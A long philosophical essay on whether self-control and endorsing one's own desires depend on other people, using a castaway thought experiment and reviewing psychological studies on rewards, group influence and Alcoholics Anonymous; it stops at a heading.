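Heath and Anderson think that people have more methods of self-control, and more powerful ones, when they involve others. People accept and meet deadlines that they know are artificial. They exercise by joining a team, give their partners permission to nag them, or seek out hard-working friends, hoping to become like them. Smokers and drinkers join mutual-help groups. To hear the Sirens safely, Ulysses needed sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders.

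First- and second-year college students procrastinate far more than the general public, but this predicts little about how they will work in other settings. That would be odd if self-control were simply a trait people carried from one setting to another. Heath and Anderson attribute the students' procrastination to losing the supports they had at home, such as a regular place to study and parents who noticed whether they were working.

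Nobody chooses all of these supports. British pubs used to call last orders fairly early, television stations stopped broadcasting around midnight, and the buses stopped running, so people went to bed partly because there was nothing else to do. Heath and Anderson argue that many of the most effective supports were "not built by us but built for us", and that private replacements tend to take effort and break down easily. They admit this could sound like an excuse for paternalism.

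A defender of solitary control could reply that Ulysses gave the order. The sailors held him to his own decision, much as the bank in Mindanao held smokers to theirs. Anderson (2013), in *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy*, allows for this reply by distinguishing "legislative" from "executive" autonomy. Executive autonomy is the ability to carry out the intentions one has autonomously chosen, and it is what the extended will supports. A person could therefore need a lot of help carrying out her decisions but none making them.

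The reply doesn't fit pub closing times so well. A man who was always in bed by midnight because the pub had shut may never have decided when to go to bed. If he wanted to be someone who goes to bed on time, he had what he wanted, but only while the licensing laws stayed the same.

It is also unclear whether pencils and closing times are literally part of a person's will or only help it. If they are part of it, the will's dependence on them is constitutive. Otherwise it is sustaining, and sometimes only developmental. Heath and Anderson describe older Chinese merchants who learned arithmetic on an abacus and can now do long calculations without one, moving their fingers slightly as they go. Some smokers in Mindanao may likewise have needed their weekly visits only at first, since they still passed the test six months after the visits stopped.

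## Does endorsing one's desires require other people?

The smokers in Mindanao already wanted to quit, and the bank helped them act on that wish. Several philosophers think people also need one another to form or keep such a wish about their own desires.

A thought experiment helps to distinguish their arguments. Suppose a thirty-year-old woman, whose family and friends have always treated her well, is the only survivor of a shipwreck. She spends the next thirty years on an island without any contact with other people. She had been trying to give up smoking, and tobacco grows wild there. She wants her desire to abstain to be the one that moves her. If she needed other people only to acquire the ability to endorse a desire, she already has everything she needs when she arrives. If she needs them to keep the ability, it should fade over time. If an actual relation to other people is part of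 the ability, she should lose the ability as soon as that relation ends.

### Being wrong about one's own view

After ten years the castaway tells herself that she still stands by her wish to abstain. She could be mistaken. Perhaps she now smokes a pipe every evening to keep off the mosquitoes and has stopped counting it as a lapse. If her endorsement is to last, its continuing must differ from its only seeming to her to continue. But she can go only by how things seem to her. Someone else could tell her that she was wrong, so perhaps only other people can supply the difference. Her dependence on them would then be constitutive, because they would be part of what makes it true that she still endorses the same desire.

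This adapts an argument about meaning from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman adds 57 and 68 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she used to mean an odd rule that agrees with addition in every sum she had done before but gives 5 for this one. Her past answers fit both rules, and so do any instructions she gave herself, since she may have understood those words oddly too. Kripke thought that her inclinations couldn't settle which rule she meant either, because people are inclined to make mistakes and some numbers are too large for anyone to add.

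The solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein gives up looking for a fact about a woman that makes it true that she means green by "green." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can judge that she means green if we observe that she uses the word as we do. On this view, a person considered without reference to any community follows no rule at all. Kripke did not commit himself to the argument.

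Blackburn (1984) replied in *The Individual Strikes Back* that a community is no better off than an individual. Its members have done a limited number of sums between them, and the odd rule fits all of those as well. Their agreement would help if it set the standard of correctness, as it might in an orchestra, where a player who hits C sharp during a C major chord is wrong because of what the others are playing. But if everyone else started saying that 57 and 68 make 5, a woman who went on saying 125 would still be right. A community might simply regard its members as following the same rule, without pointing to any further fact, but Blackburn saw no reason why an individual could not likewise regard herself today as following the rule she followed yesterday.

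He also thought a lone person could discover her own mistakes. If she sorts her sensations into kinds and uses those kinds to predict what she will feel next, some of her predictions will fail. The castaway can tell herself that the evening pipe doesn't count, but if she gave up smoking to get rid of her cough, the cough may come back.

Blackburn borrowed another example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, about someone alone on an island from birth who finds a Rubik's cube and learns to solve it on demand. Kusch (2002), in *Normativity and Community*, quotes Norman Lillegard's objection that such a person would have no idea that the cube had a solution. Even if Lillegard is right, this shows only that people must first learn from others what it is to get something right, which the castaway had done long before the shipwreck.

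Kusch thinks she would still be in difficulty. He points out that his family can browbeat him, surprise him with an argument or refuse to drop the subject, whereas his past self can't answer back and his present self decides when the discussion is over. He imagines that he and his wife adopted a rule of running in the morning without thinking about hangovers or visiting relatives. If he kept the rule alone, he argues, he would decide what it required each time he applied it, so whatever seemed right to him would be right.

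This is a real problem for the castaway who resolved to give up her pipe. She can decide that her resolution never covered smoking to keep mosquitoes away, and nobody will object. But the problem arises only in unclear cases. If she smoked all day for pleasure, she would be breaking her resolution, whatever she decided it covered.

Kusch also requires more than most philosophers on his side of the dispute, who ask only that a person has at some time belonged to a group that follows rules. He requires that she belong to one now, and that its other members follow the same rule. If a widow has made it a rule never to sell her husband's piano, and has told nobody, then on Kusch's view she isn't following a rule, which is hard to believe.

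How far Kripke's puzzle applies also depends on what endorsement is. Bratman's policies are effectively rules, so the puzzle applies to them directly. It applies less to satisfaction in Frankfurt's later sense, which is only the absence of any tendency to change, because whether the castaway has such a tendency doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a rule.

### The words for judging a desire

In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, Taylor argues that people need languages to define who they are, and that nobody acquires these alone. He counts art, gesture and love as languages, as well as words. We learn them from people who matter to us, whom the social psychologist George Herbert Mead called "significant others". If the castaway rejects her craving because it is degrading, she is using a word that other people taught her, along with examples of what degrades someone.

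This is a good argument for developmental dependence, at least for endorsements that rest on strong evaluation, in which a person judges the worth of a desire. It may not cover every endorsement, since someone might want her craving not to move her without having any word for what is wrong with it.

Taylor also thinks our conversations with other people continue after they have gone. The website Contemporary Thinkers quotes him as writing that our parents may disappear from our lives, yet "the conversation with them continues within us as long as we live". If this inner conversation is enough, the castaway, who still has it, doesn't need company to maintain her language of self-definition.

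But the castaway's remembered mother may not be enough, because she can say only what the castaway can imagine her saying. In *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, Pears wonders whether Robinson Crusoe's use of words might have slipped without his noticing while he was alone. The castaway would soon find out if she began to call the poisonous berries by the name of the safe ones. But if "degrading" gradually came to mean no more to her than "bad for the lungs", nothing on the island would correct her. She could still prefer one desire to another, but she would have fewer ways to explain why, even to herself.

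So Taylor's argument also supports the view that endorsing one's desires continues to depend on other people. This dependence would take time to become apparent, and it concerns the terms in which people judge their desires more than their ability to side with some desires over others.

### Being ready to answer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andrea Westlund thinks a self-governing person is disposed to hold herself answerable to others for the commitments that guide her actions. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to consider other people's criticisms and respond to them, even if they never convince her, and the other isn't. Westlund thinks only the first governs herself.

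The same idea is plausible for endorsement. Suppose a man says he is glad to be so ambitious, but when his daughter asks him why, he can't take in the question and responds as if she had asked about somebody else. We might suspect that his ambition drives him without his really endorsing it. If endorsing a desire differs from merely being driven by it because the person is ready to answer for it, and answering is something one person does to another, then endorsement involves other people by definition.

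John Christman replied to Westlund in *Commentaries on Catriona Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera*, by Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011). He argued that if the point of answering critics is to make sure one has good reasons, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions just as well. Westlund herself allows that the critics may be imaginary. In that case, relationships matter only insofar as someone needs them to reflect well, and Christman thinks some people don't.

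In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) answered that being able to examine reasons is not enough for self-governance. A deeply deferential person may be able to weigh objections and construct arguments but not expect herself to do so. A self-governing person feels that she owes an answer to legitimate questions. Westlund considers this expectation relational because one person holds another to it, or holds herself to it because she is sensitive to what others can fairly ask.

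This seems right about what the attitude involves, but it doesn't show that anyone else has to be there. Westlund more or less says so when she discusses people whose surroundings rarely prompt them to question their values. She separates someone who is "answerable but unchallenged" from someone who isn't answerable at all, because the first is open to rethinking their values. She suggests that most of us have some deep values that nobody has ever challenged, and that these may still be our own.

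The castaway is ready to answer for her desires, even though no one is there to challenge her. Similarly, a man who would return a lost wallet is honest even if he never finds one. His honesty still concerns how he would treat other people, and her readiness is still a readiness to answer to them. Westlund's claim is therefore constitutive, in that this relation to others is part of what endorsing one's desires is, but the others need only be possible people.

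### Trusting one's own judgment

Before a person can decide which of her desires she endorses, she has to think her own opinion is worth something. Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth argue in "Autonomy, Vulnerability, Recognition, and Justice" (2005) that autonomy requires trust in one's own feelings and judgment, respect for oneself as someone entitled to decide, and a sense that one's projects are worthwhile. They hold that these attitudes depend on recognition from others. Close relationships support self-trust, legal rights support self-respect, and communities that value what a person does support her self-esteem.

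The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Paul Benson's case of an excitable, imaginative woman who is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician, treats her as mentally unstable, and she comes to share his opinion because she trusts him and it has the authority of medicine. Benson holds that she can still reason perfectly well but has lost her autonomy, because she no longer thinks herself fit to answer for what she does. This could prevent her from endorsing any desire, since whenever she noticed that she wanted a desire to move her, she could attribute that to mental illness.

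Cases like this one show that contempt can destroy a person's trust in herself, but not that the trust would fail without anyone to support it. Jeering can ruin a singer's confidence even if she can sing alone without applause. Nobody tells the castaway she is hysterical, so these cases don't show that she would lose her trust in herself.

Carolyn McLeod's example of Anna comes closer to what is needed. After a miscarriage at six weeks, Anna was in turmoil and felt unable to put her emotions into words. McLeod thinks this was partly because people around her showed no sympathy for her grief. They may not have thought badly of her, but they didn't see the miscarriage as a death that called for mourning. Even here, though, other people gave her reason to think that her feelings made no sense, which nobody on the island would do.

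The castaway's successes might give her some confidence in her judgment. If her roof keeps out the rain, she has reason to trust her judgment about roofs. It is less clear what could reassure her that she is a good judge of what is worth wanting. After a bad year she might think that all her resolutions were foolish, and a friend could have helped her then.

Philosophers also disagree about how much self-regard a person needs. In his comments on Westlund's view, Benson argued that a person must see herself as competent and worthy to answer before she can hold herself answerable. Westlund agreed that severe self-doubt could undermine autonomy, but replied that too much confidence could too, since people who are certain of themselves don't listen. She was reluctant to require any particular opinion of oneself, because human psychology is too complicated. In *A Relational Account of Intellectual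 Autonomy*, Elzinga (2019) takes a position closer to Benson's, arguing that thinking for oneself requires a sense of one's standing as an equal among others who seek knowledge. Benson and Elzinga both require an attitude toward oneself, which the castaway could have brought with her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia classes both McLeod's view and Benson's as constitutive, but neither makes actual recognition by others part of endorsement. McLeod requires that a person's trust in herself be justified, so it matters whether she is competent, but her competence isn't a relation to anyone else. Benson requires that she think herself able to meet demands that others might appropriately make, and these others, like Westlund's critics, can be merely possible. The case for actual recognition is stronger as a claim about how people develop and maintain such attitudes toward themselves. Catriona Mackenzie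 says that people can sustain these attitudes only in relations of mutual recognition.

### Errors that someone else can see

MacIntyre draws an argument for deliberating with others from Aristotle and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aristotle observed that people deliberate together on important matters because they don't rely on themselves for certainty. Aquinas added that someone deliberating alone is always liable to focus on some aspects of a case and neglect others, and that consulting other people can remedy this. MacIntyre thinks such deliberation can be crucial when a family, school or workplace is in crisis. It also bears on how a person should fit her various roles into a single life.

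His argument is about practical judgment in general, but it applies well to desires. Suppose a man wants to move his family to another city, and is glad to be motivated by concern for his children. He has honestly compared the schools and the house prices. His sister points out that he first mentioned moving the week his rival got promoted. He hadn't considered this, and might never have done so on his own.

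Since people go on making new mistakes, the argument supports sustaining dependence on other people. One reply is that people who are liable to error may still be able to correct it themselves. The man could wait six months, reread his diary and notice the date. But self-correction is less reliable here than in arithmetic. Someone who checks a sum twice is unlikely to make the same slip both times, whereas someone who doesn't want to see his own envy will probably overlook it again for the same reason.

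Other people have blind spots too. The sister, for example, may want her brother to stay because she dislikes looking after their parents alone. MacIntyre accepts that it matters whom we deliberate with and how. The argument requires only that other people's blind spots often differ from our own.

It is harder to say exactly what the man would lack without his sister. He would endorse a desire with or without her, but without her he would misidentify it, and might disown it if he saw it clearly. Even on Frankfurt's account, people can be wrong about their own desires, including what they want to want. So MacIntyre's argument concerns how reliably people endorse the desires they think they are endorsing, which matters for securing endorsement, but it doesn't show that a person deliberating alone endorses nothing.

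### Being held responsible

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the English philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways of regarding people. We can resent them, feel grateful to them and take part in ordinary relationships with them, or we can take what he called the objective attitude and see them as something to manage or treat. In "Scaffolding Agency" (2019), Victoria McGeer builds on this by arguing that attitudes such as resentment help to develop and maintain the capacities that make people responsible.

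A mother who tells her six-year-old, "You knew your brother was saving that," may be wrong, since perhaps he hardly thought about it. But she has treated him as a person who can take such things into account, and next time he may. Something similar can happen with adults. When a friend says to a smoker, "I thought you'd stopped," he treats her as someone with a view about her smoking, though she may have stopped thinking about it. Now she has to say that she has changed her mind or admit that she has lapsed, and either answer requires her to take a position.

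This supports the view that people depend on others both to develop the capacity to endorse their desires and to sustain it. A natural objection is that adults can hold themselves to account. The castaway can reproach herself for smoking as sharply as any friend would. A friend may also achieve less than he hopes, since the smoker might hide her cigarettes from him.

McGeer's view allows a reply to the first point. If the capacity needs upkeep, the habit of self-reproach may need it too. Someone with no one else to hold them to account can always excuse their own faults. How quickly people living alone become lenient with themselves is an empirical question.

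### Thirty years alone

Suppose a castaway wakes up on her first morning ashore wanting a cigarette, but also wanting that desire not to move her to act. It would be odd to say that she has already lost the ability to endorse her desires. Colin McGinn, whom Kusch quotes, similarly suggests that if everyone else died while you were asleep, you could still follow rules when you woke up. Kusch replies that this just restates the view he rejects.

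He could also say that the castaway hasn't left society yet. Someone out of everyone's sight may still make plans that involve other people and anticipate their blame. Kusch notes that intuitions differ about Crusoe's twenty-six years alone. Some people think of those years as a very long gap between meetings, while others think they are too long to count as a gap.

Suppose everyone else dies during the castaway's fifth year, and she never learns of it. If endorsing her desires requires belonging to an actual community, she loses the ability to do so that day, although nothing changes in what she thinks, feels or does. If it requires only that she still think of herself as one person among others, she needs nothing outside her own mind. The second view is much easier to accept, and it means that none of the arguments shows that endorsement constitutively depends on actual people.

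The other losses would come at different times:

| Argument | What she would lose | When | Dependence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | A check on unclear cases, such as the evening pipe | At the first unclear case | Developmental, and sustaining in part |
| Language | Finer terms for judging her desires | Over many years | Developmental, and sustaining for those terms |
| Answerability | Occasions to answer, though not her readiness | At once | Constitutive, but only of possible critics |
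| Recognition | Support when she doubts herself | After a serious failure | Developmental, and sustaining for some people |
| Shared deliberation | Correction of her blind spots | At once, with errors building up later | Sustaining |
| Being held responsible | Pressure to notice her lapses | As self-reproach weakens, if it does | Developmental and sustaining |

Baumann argues that philosophers have drawn the distinction between causal and constitutive dependence with a single moment in mind, and have neglected how people govern themselves over time. The castaway's case supports this. At any moment she may seem to have everything that endorsement requires, because losing a source of correction doesn't immediately make her judgment worse. But if she makes one small mistake a year and never notices any of them, she may end up far from the view she thinks she still holds.

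The losses could also add to one another. If the meaning of "degrading" has narrowed for her, the critics she imagines will have less to accuse her of. If she has grown lenient, she may not imagine them very often. She could still want some of her desires to move her and others not to, and she might be entirely satisfied with the result, but she would be less able to tell whether she still held the view she landed with.

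As far as we know, nobody who came back to describe such isolation had been alone as long as she was. The Scottish sailor Alexander Selkirk spent more than four years alone on a Pacific island before a ship picked him up in 1709. Its captain, Woodes Rogers, wrote that Selkirk had lost so much of his speech from lack of use that the crew could hardly understand him. Yet Selkirk said he had been a better Christian on the island than ever before, and feared he would never be as good again. If he was right, which nobody else had been there to check, solitude had damaged his speech while bringing his desires closer to what he endorsed.

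### Nonsocial, hybrid and purely social views

In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett sorts theories of autonomy by how far they define it in social terms. Pure nonsocial views, where he places Frankfurt and Christman, make no essential reference to other people. Hybrid views add social conditions, such as freedom from coercion or domination. He includes Dworkin's 1976 account, Joseph Raz and Oshana in this group. Purely social views, such as Westlund's, use social conditions alone. Garnett defends another view of this kind, which concerns how hard it is for others to bend someone to their will.

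Garnett adds in a note that a view can be purely nonsocial and still give a thoroughly social account of how people become autonomous. Frankfurt could therefore accept that people learn from others how to judge their desires, and that a child becomes responsible partly because adults treat him as if he already were. He could also accept that the castaway's judgment would slowly get worse without company, since his definition doesn't have to mention what her judgment needs in order to keep working.

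Watson and Bratman belong with the nonsocial views, because neither mentions other people in saying what makes a desire someone's own. Taylor's point about learning a language is compatible with their views. Garnett lists a 1991 paper by Benson as nonsocial, but Benson's later account looks hybrid, since it requires people not only to reflect critically but also to see themselves as competent to answer others. Anderson and Honneth are harder to place, because it isn't always clear whether they treat recognition as part of autonomy or as something people need in order to become and stay autonomous.

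Kusch argues that nobody can follow a rule without a community that shares it. If he is right, having one of Bratman's policies also requires a community, even though Bratman doesn't include one in his definition.

But the scale measures theories of autonomy, and a person can lack autonomy while endorsing her desires. In an example from Raz, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a wild animal hounds a woman on a desert island. Raz thinks she lacks autonomy because she has so few options, but she can still want to be moved by courage rather than panic. Oshana's enslaved man has no power over the direction of his life, yet he may still endorse his desire to learn to read.

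One can therefore consistently hold a hybrid view of autonomy and a nonsocial view of endorsement. Someone who uses Westlund's idea as an account of endorsement has to refer to other people in the definition, but the castaway can still satisfy it. She has to be the kind of person who would think a sailor deserved an answer if he landed after thirty years and asked why she never touched the tobacco.

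## What does the evidence show about social reinforcement of desires?

Social reinforcement is the strengthening or weakening of a desire by other people's rewards, approval, disapproval or example. Psychologists have studied it by giving people rewards or praise, or telling them what others do, and then watching what they choose. These are small influences compared with leaving a woman on an island for thirty years to see what happens to her endorsements, which no researcher could do.

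It is easy to change what someone does without changing what he wants. Suppose a boy's parents pay him to visit his grandfather on Sundays, and he goes every week. He may want only the money. If he also starts phoning on Wednesdays without being paid, he has probably come to want his grandfather's company.

He could still be unhappy about this, perhaps because he realises that he mostly goes to hear himself praised and wishes he didn't need that. Then his parents have given him a desire he doesn't endorse. And if he loses interest a month after the payments end, the change didn't last.

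Evidence that other people have shaped the desires someone endorses should therefore show that the desire changed and not only the act, that the person endorses the change, and that the change outlasts the reinforcement. If the change doesn't last, it isn't always clear why. The boy may never have wanted to see his grandfather, or he may really have wanted to while his parents took an interest, in which case his desire depended on them.

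### How reward could create a desire

In the standard neuroscientific picture, which Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, outline, a creature anticipates a reward and compares it with the reward it actually gets. It learns from the difference, known as the prediction error. A simple version of the rule is:

new V = V + a(R − V)

Suppose a mother gives her daughter sweets for sharing her toys. *V* is the reward the girl expects from sharing, *R* is the reward she gets, and *a* is how fast she learns. If *R* is 10 and *a* is 0.5, *V* rises from 0 to 5, 7.5 and then 8.75 over the first three times she shares. If the sweets then stop, *V* falls to about 4.4 the next time and 2.2 the time after.

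So far the girl has learned only that sharing pays. She might share eagerly and want nothing but sweets.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to represent it as a reward, which means using representations of it to drive this kind of reward-based learning. On this view, a new desire changes what counts towards *R* in the formula. If her friend's pleasure has become a reward for the girl, she can learn things from it that never earned her sweets, such as which jokes make him laugh.

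Schroeder thinks such desires can arise by association. A baby already wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother is often there just before it gets them. The baby may notice that she is useful and want her there as a means, but even if it never notices, the learning that follows each satisfied desire tends to make it want her presence for its own sake. In the same way, if the girl keeps getting sweets just after her friend smiles, she may come to want the smile.

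This would explain how someone can come to want a thing for its own sake after pursuing it only for the sake of something else. She wouldn't need a reason of the right kind, because the desire would form by association rather than by reasoning.

It can be hard to tell when this has happened, though. Dog trainers use a click that the dog has learned to connect with food. The dog will learn new tricks for the click, but the click stops working if the food never comes again. The girl's interest in her friend's smile might depend on sweets in the same way. We would know more if her interest lasted a long time without them.

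Critics usually object that Schroeder's theory separates desire from everything we ordinarily know about it. It implies that a creature could desire sunny days without feeling any better when the sun came out or being inclined to try to bring them about. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, so scientists can discover that it differs from what people assumed. He argues that the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine, is the common cause of the actions, feelings and thoughts we associate with desire, and that its output is a form of unconscious learning.

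Someone who rejects this definition of desire can still accept the story about the baby, who presumably also reaches for its mother and feels better when she comes. The story matters more here than the definition because it shows how reinforcement could pass the first test.

Association can't ensure that a person endorses the desire it creates. A man may have acquired a taste for cigarettes because his friends were always there when he smoked, and hate having that taste.

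### Rewards that weaken a desire

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, found that rewards seemed to make children less keen to help than they were to begin with. Rewards could never have this effect if they worked only in the way described above.

The researchers randomly divided 36 German toddlers into three groups of 12. A woman at a desk kept dropping things, such as a pen, and reaching for them without success. When children in one group handed the object back, she gave them a cube that made a jingling noise in a toy machine and told them it was for helping. She thanked and praised children in the second group. With the third group, she took the object and carried on working.

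Once a child had helped five times, the researchers stopped giving cubes and praise. They also put a musical toy in the opposite corner, so that children had to leave it to help. Children who had received nothing earlier helped 89% of the time, and those who had received praise helped 81% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had received cubes helped only 53% of the time.

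The learning rule doesn't predict this. Suppose helping is worth 10 to a toddler and the cube she gets for it is worth another 10. The value she expects from helping rises towards 20, then falls back towards 10 when the cubes stop. It never falls below 10, so she should help at least as much as a child who never got a cube.

Warneken and Tomasello suggest that the rewarded children came to see helping as a means to something else. If so, the cubes weakened a desire, which would pass the first test. But the children may just have been disappointed when the woman stopped giving them cubes. Because the researchers tested them in the same session, we don't know whether they would have helped as usual the next day. The second test also can't apply to children this young, whom Frankfurt counted as wantons.

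The result also concerns children who were already willing to help. Another 18 never reached the later stage because they wouldn't leave their parent or helped too rarely. Warneken and Tomasello allow that rewards might be useful when a child has little inclination to help.

Later work supports the finding but doesn't settle what explains it. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) extended it to sharing that costs the child something. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the helping experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. In the original study, 10 of the 12 rewarded toddlers also went on helping at least some of the time, so the two results differ less than they seem to.

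Psychologists have studied this effect mostly with activities people enjoy. In an early experiment that Warneken and Tomasello describe, children aged three to five who liked drawing drew less in their free time after they had drawn for a promised reward. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Researchers often measure it by stopping the rewards, letting people do what they like, and seeing whether they continue the activity.

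Rewards reduced this free-choice activity by 0.40 standard deviations when people got them just for taking part, by 0.36 for finishing, and by 0.28 for doing well. A drop of 0.40 means that about two thirds of unrewarded people did more of the activity than the average rewarded person. Positive feedback increased it.

People's self-reported interest fell less than their activity did, by 0.15 standard deviations when they were paid for taking part and by 0.17 when they were paid for finishing. So some of the drop in activity may not reflect a change in desire. A student who has earned two dollars for a puzzle may feel done with it for the day but still like puzzles about as much as before.

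Critics thought the danger was exaggerated. Cameron and Pierce concluded in 1994 that rewards did little harm and that teachers could easily avoid what harm there was. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues*, a further meta-analysis, restated the critics' case. It found harm only when the activity was interesting and the reward was material, promised beforehand and loosely tied to how well people did. Rewarding people for dull tasks made them more likely to choose those tasks later.

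The two sides still disagree about paying people for doing well, which lowered free-choice activity in one analysis and did no harm in the other. But both found that praise does not generally reduce people's interest in an activity, and that promising them a prize just for doing something they already enjoy can reduce it.

This applies to MacIntyre's example of a child who is given sweets to play chess. The child has no wish to play at first, so there is no interest for the sweets to weaken, and they are probably a reasonable way to start. They might do harm if the adult kept giving them for every game after the child had begun to enjoy playing.

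These experiments are less informative about desiring the good. Someone can enjoy a puzzle without thinking it matters, and a nurse can want her patients to be comfortable without enjoying the work involved. The toddlers' helping is closer to what Aristotle had in mind, but they were too young to choose it as a just person would.

### Following the group

Other people also influence desires by example. Doebel and Munakata (2018), in *Group Influences on Engaging Self-Control*, gave American children aged three to five a marshmallow and told them they could have two if they waited. Before leaving the room, the experimenter gave each child a green T-shirt and showed them photographs of other children in the "green group". The researchers randomly assigned each child to hear either that the green group had waited for two marshmallows and an orange group hadn't, or the reverse. They stopped the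 test after 15 minutes.

The first experiment had 90 children and the second 87:

| What children heard | Median wait, first experiment | Median wait, second experiment | How often they preferred children who wait, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their group waited | 15.0 minutes | 15.0 minutes | 74% |
| Their group didn't wait | 9.5 minutes | 5.8 minutes | 53% |
| Nothing about waiting | 3.0 minutes | Not tested | Not tested |

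The first experiment gave weak evidence. A difference as large as the one between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The second experiment's result was clearer (p = 0.015).

Most of the children probably wanted two marshmallows all along, and hearing about the green group may have helped them wait longer. Their longer waiting therefore doesn't show that they wanted anything new. In Frankfurt's terms, the group might have affected which of their desires became their will.

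The measure in the last column is closer to endorsement. After the test, the experimenter described pairs of unfamiliar children, one of whom had waited for a larger reward, and asked questions such as which was nicer. The unfamiliar children belonged to neither group, so loyalty to the green group gave the children tested no reason to favour the one who waited. They seem to have started to think more highly of waiting itself. A second-order volition could grow from this kind of judgment, but the judgment isn't one itself, since a child can admire patience in others without wanting to be moved by it.

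Munakata, Yanaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Group Influences on Children's Delay of Gratification*, gave 106 Japanese preschoolers six choices between one sticker now and three later. The children chose to wait 59% of the time if their group had waited and 43% if it hadn't. Those whose group had waited also more often preferred unfamiliar children who waited (63% versus 50%).

The two studies differ on whether children have to feel that they belong to a group to follow its example. In the second American experiment, the group's example had a clear effect only on children who favoured their own group on questions such as who should get a sticker. In Japan, the researchers weakened this loyalty by putting a child's supposed partner from an earlier puzzle into the orange group. The children then favoured their own group only 44% of the time, compared with 64% otherwise, but they followed its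 example just as much.

None of this evidence passes the third test, because the experimenters asked their last questions soon after telling the children about the groups. A child who admired patience then may have forgotten about it within hours. A real group would set the example every day, but its influence would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else about the children in it.

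### When people choose their company

Outside the laboratory, people usually choose their friends, which makes it easy to overestimate how much those friends influence them. Suppose 50 of 100 drinkers are determined to stop. With or without a support group, 60% of the determined drinkers will stop, and 20% of the others will. If 40 of the determined drinkers and 10 of the others join a group, 26 of its 50 members will stop (52%), compared with 14 of the 50 people who stayed away (28%). The group will seem to have nearly doubled people's chances of stopping, even though it had no effect.

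If a researcher tossed a coin to decide who joined, each side would have about 25 determined drinkers, and about 40% of each side would stop drinking. Random assignment works because it makes the two sides alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. It also deals with the problem that friends often live through the same events. If a circle of smokers all quit in the same month, they may have influenced one another, or the price of cigarettes may have gone up.

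Researchers usually can't assign people friends, but they can assign some people to receive encouragement to join a group. They have done this with Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members meet to help one another stop drinking. In twelve-step facilitation, a professional encourages patients to take part in its meetings. A 2020 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered 27 studies with 10,565 participants, according to HealthDay (2020). The studies compared this approach with treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

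Kelly, Abry and colleagues (2020) summarised the review for clinicians in *Alcoholics Anonymous and 12-Step Facilitation Treatments for Alcohol Use Disorder*. The 12-step approach did about as well as other treatments on most measures of drinking, and better on continuous abstinence and remission. In its summary, the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion claims superiority only for programmes in which the professional followed a manual. Other programmes may have done only as well as the alternatives.

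The physician Richard Saitz was more cautious. In a commentary, *Are Alcoholics Anonymous and Other 12-step Programs Effective for Alcohol Use Disorder?*, he pointed out that the studies had a substantial risk of bias. He also objected that they had tested therapy or intensive referral in support of attendance, not Alcoholics Anonymous itself. Because patients in these programmes also saw a professional, we can't credit their fellow members with the whole effect. It is still reasonable to think the meetings contributed, since the therapy was largely aimed at getting people to attend them.

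One explanation is that members replace friends who drink with friends who don't. Finding that members with more sober friends drink less wouldn't establish this, even within a randomised trial. Only the encouragement was assigned at random, so the change in friends could be a result of drinking less. A man who has stopped drinking may drop his old friends because they bore him. A better test would randomly give some patients extra help in finding sober friends.

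Like the urine tests in Mindanao, abstinence doesn't show that the craving has gone. And many people who enter treatment presumably already want their desire to stay sober to prevail, so the group more likely helps them act on that desire than leads them to endorse it. Members can also keep going to meetings for years, so even long sobriety is little evidence of whether the change would last if the meetings stopped.

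### From compliance to endorsement

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who worked on the 1999 meta-analysis, also developed self-determination theory, which describes how people take on values from others. They call this process internalisation and distinguish several stages of it.

The boy who visits his grandfather for money is merely complying. If the payments end and he keeps going because he would feel guilty staying at home, he has taken in his parents' demand without agreeing with it, which the theory calls introjection. If he comes to think that an old man shouldn't have to spend every Sunday alone, he identifies with the reason for going. In the fullest form, integration, he fits this value together with his others. He might notice, for example, that he expects loyalty from his friends but has not been very loyal to his own family.

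Introjection shows why lasting behaviour isn't enough. The boy's guilt could keep him visiting for years after people stopped rewarding him or checking on him. An observer might conclude that his parents had taught him to care. But his guilt is like the guilt about divorce in Watson's example, and he might gladly take a pill that removed it.

Identification is much closer to what this account has called endorsement. The boy has to stand behind his wish to visit his grandfather, but he doesn't have to enjoy the visits. Researchers usually judge which stage someone has reached by asking why he does what he does. This is better than only counting visits, but a boy who visits out of guilt may well say that he cares.

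According to self-determination theory, people internalise a value more fully when others explain the reasons for it, admit that it may be unpleasant to follow, and leave them some choice. When pressured, people tend only to comply or to act out of guilt. The theory also holds that people need to feel competent, willing in what they do, and close to others, and that they more readily adopt the values of people they feel close to.

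This theory fits some of the experiments. A toddler who hears that she gets a cube for helping may feel controlled, whereas one who is praised learns that she has done something well. But praise can control people too. If the boy visits his grandfather only so that his mother will call him kind, he is still working for a reward. The theory also fits the American children better than the Japanese children, who followed their group even when they felt less attached to it.

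### Influence and need

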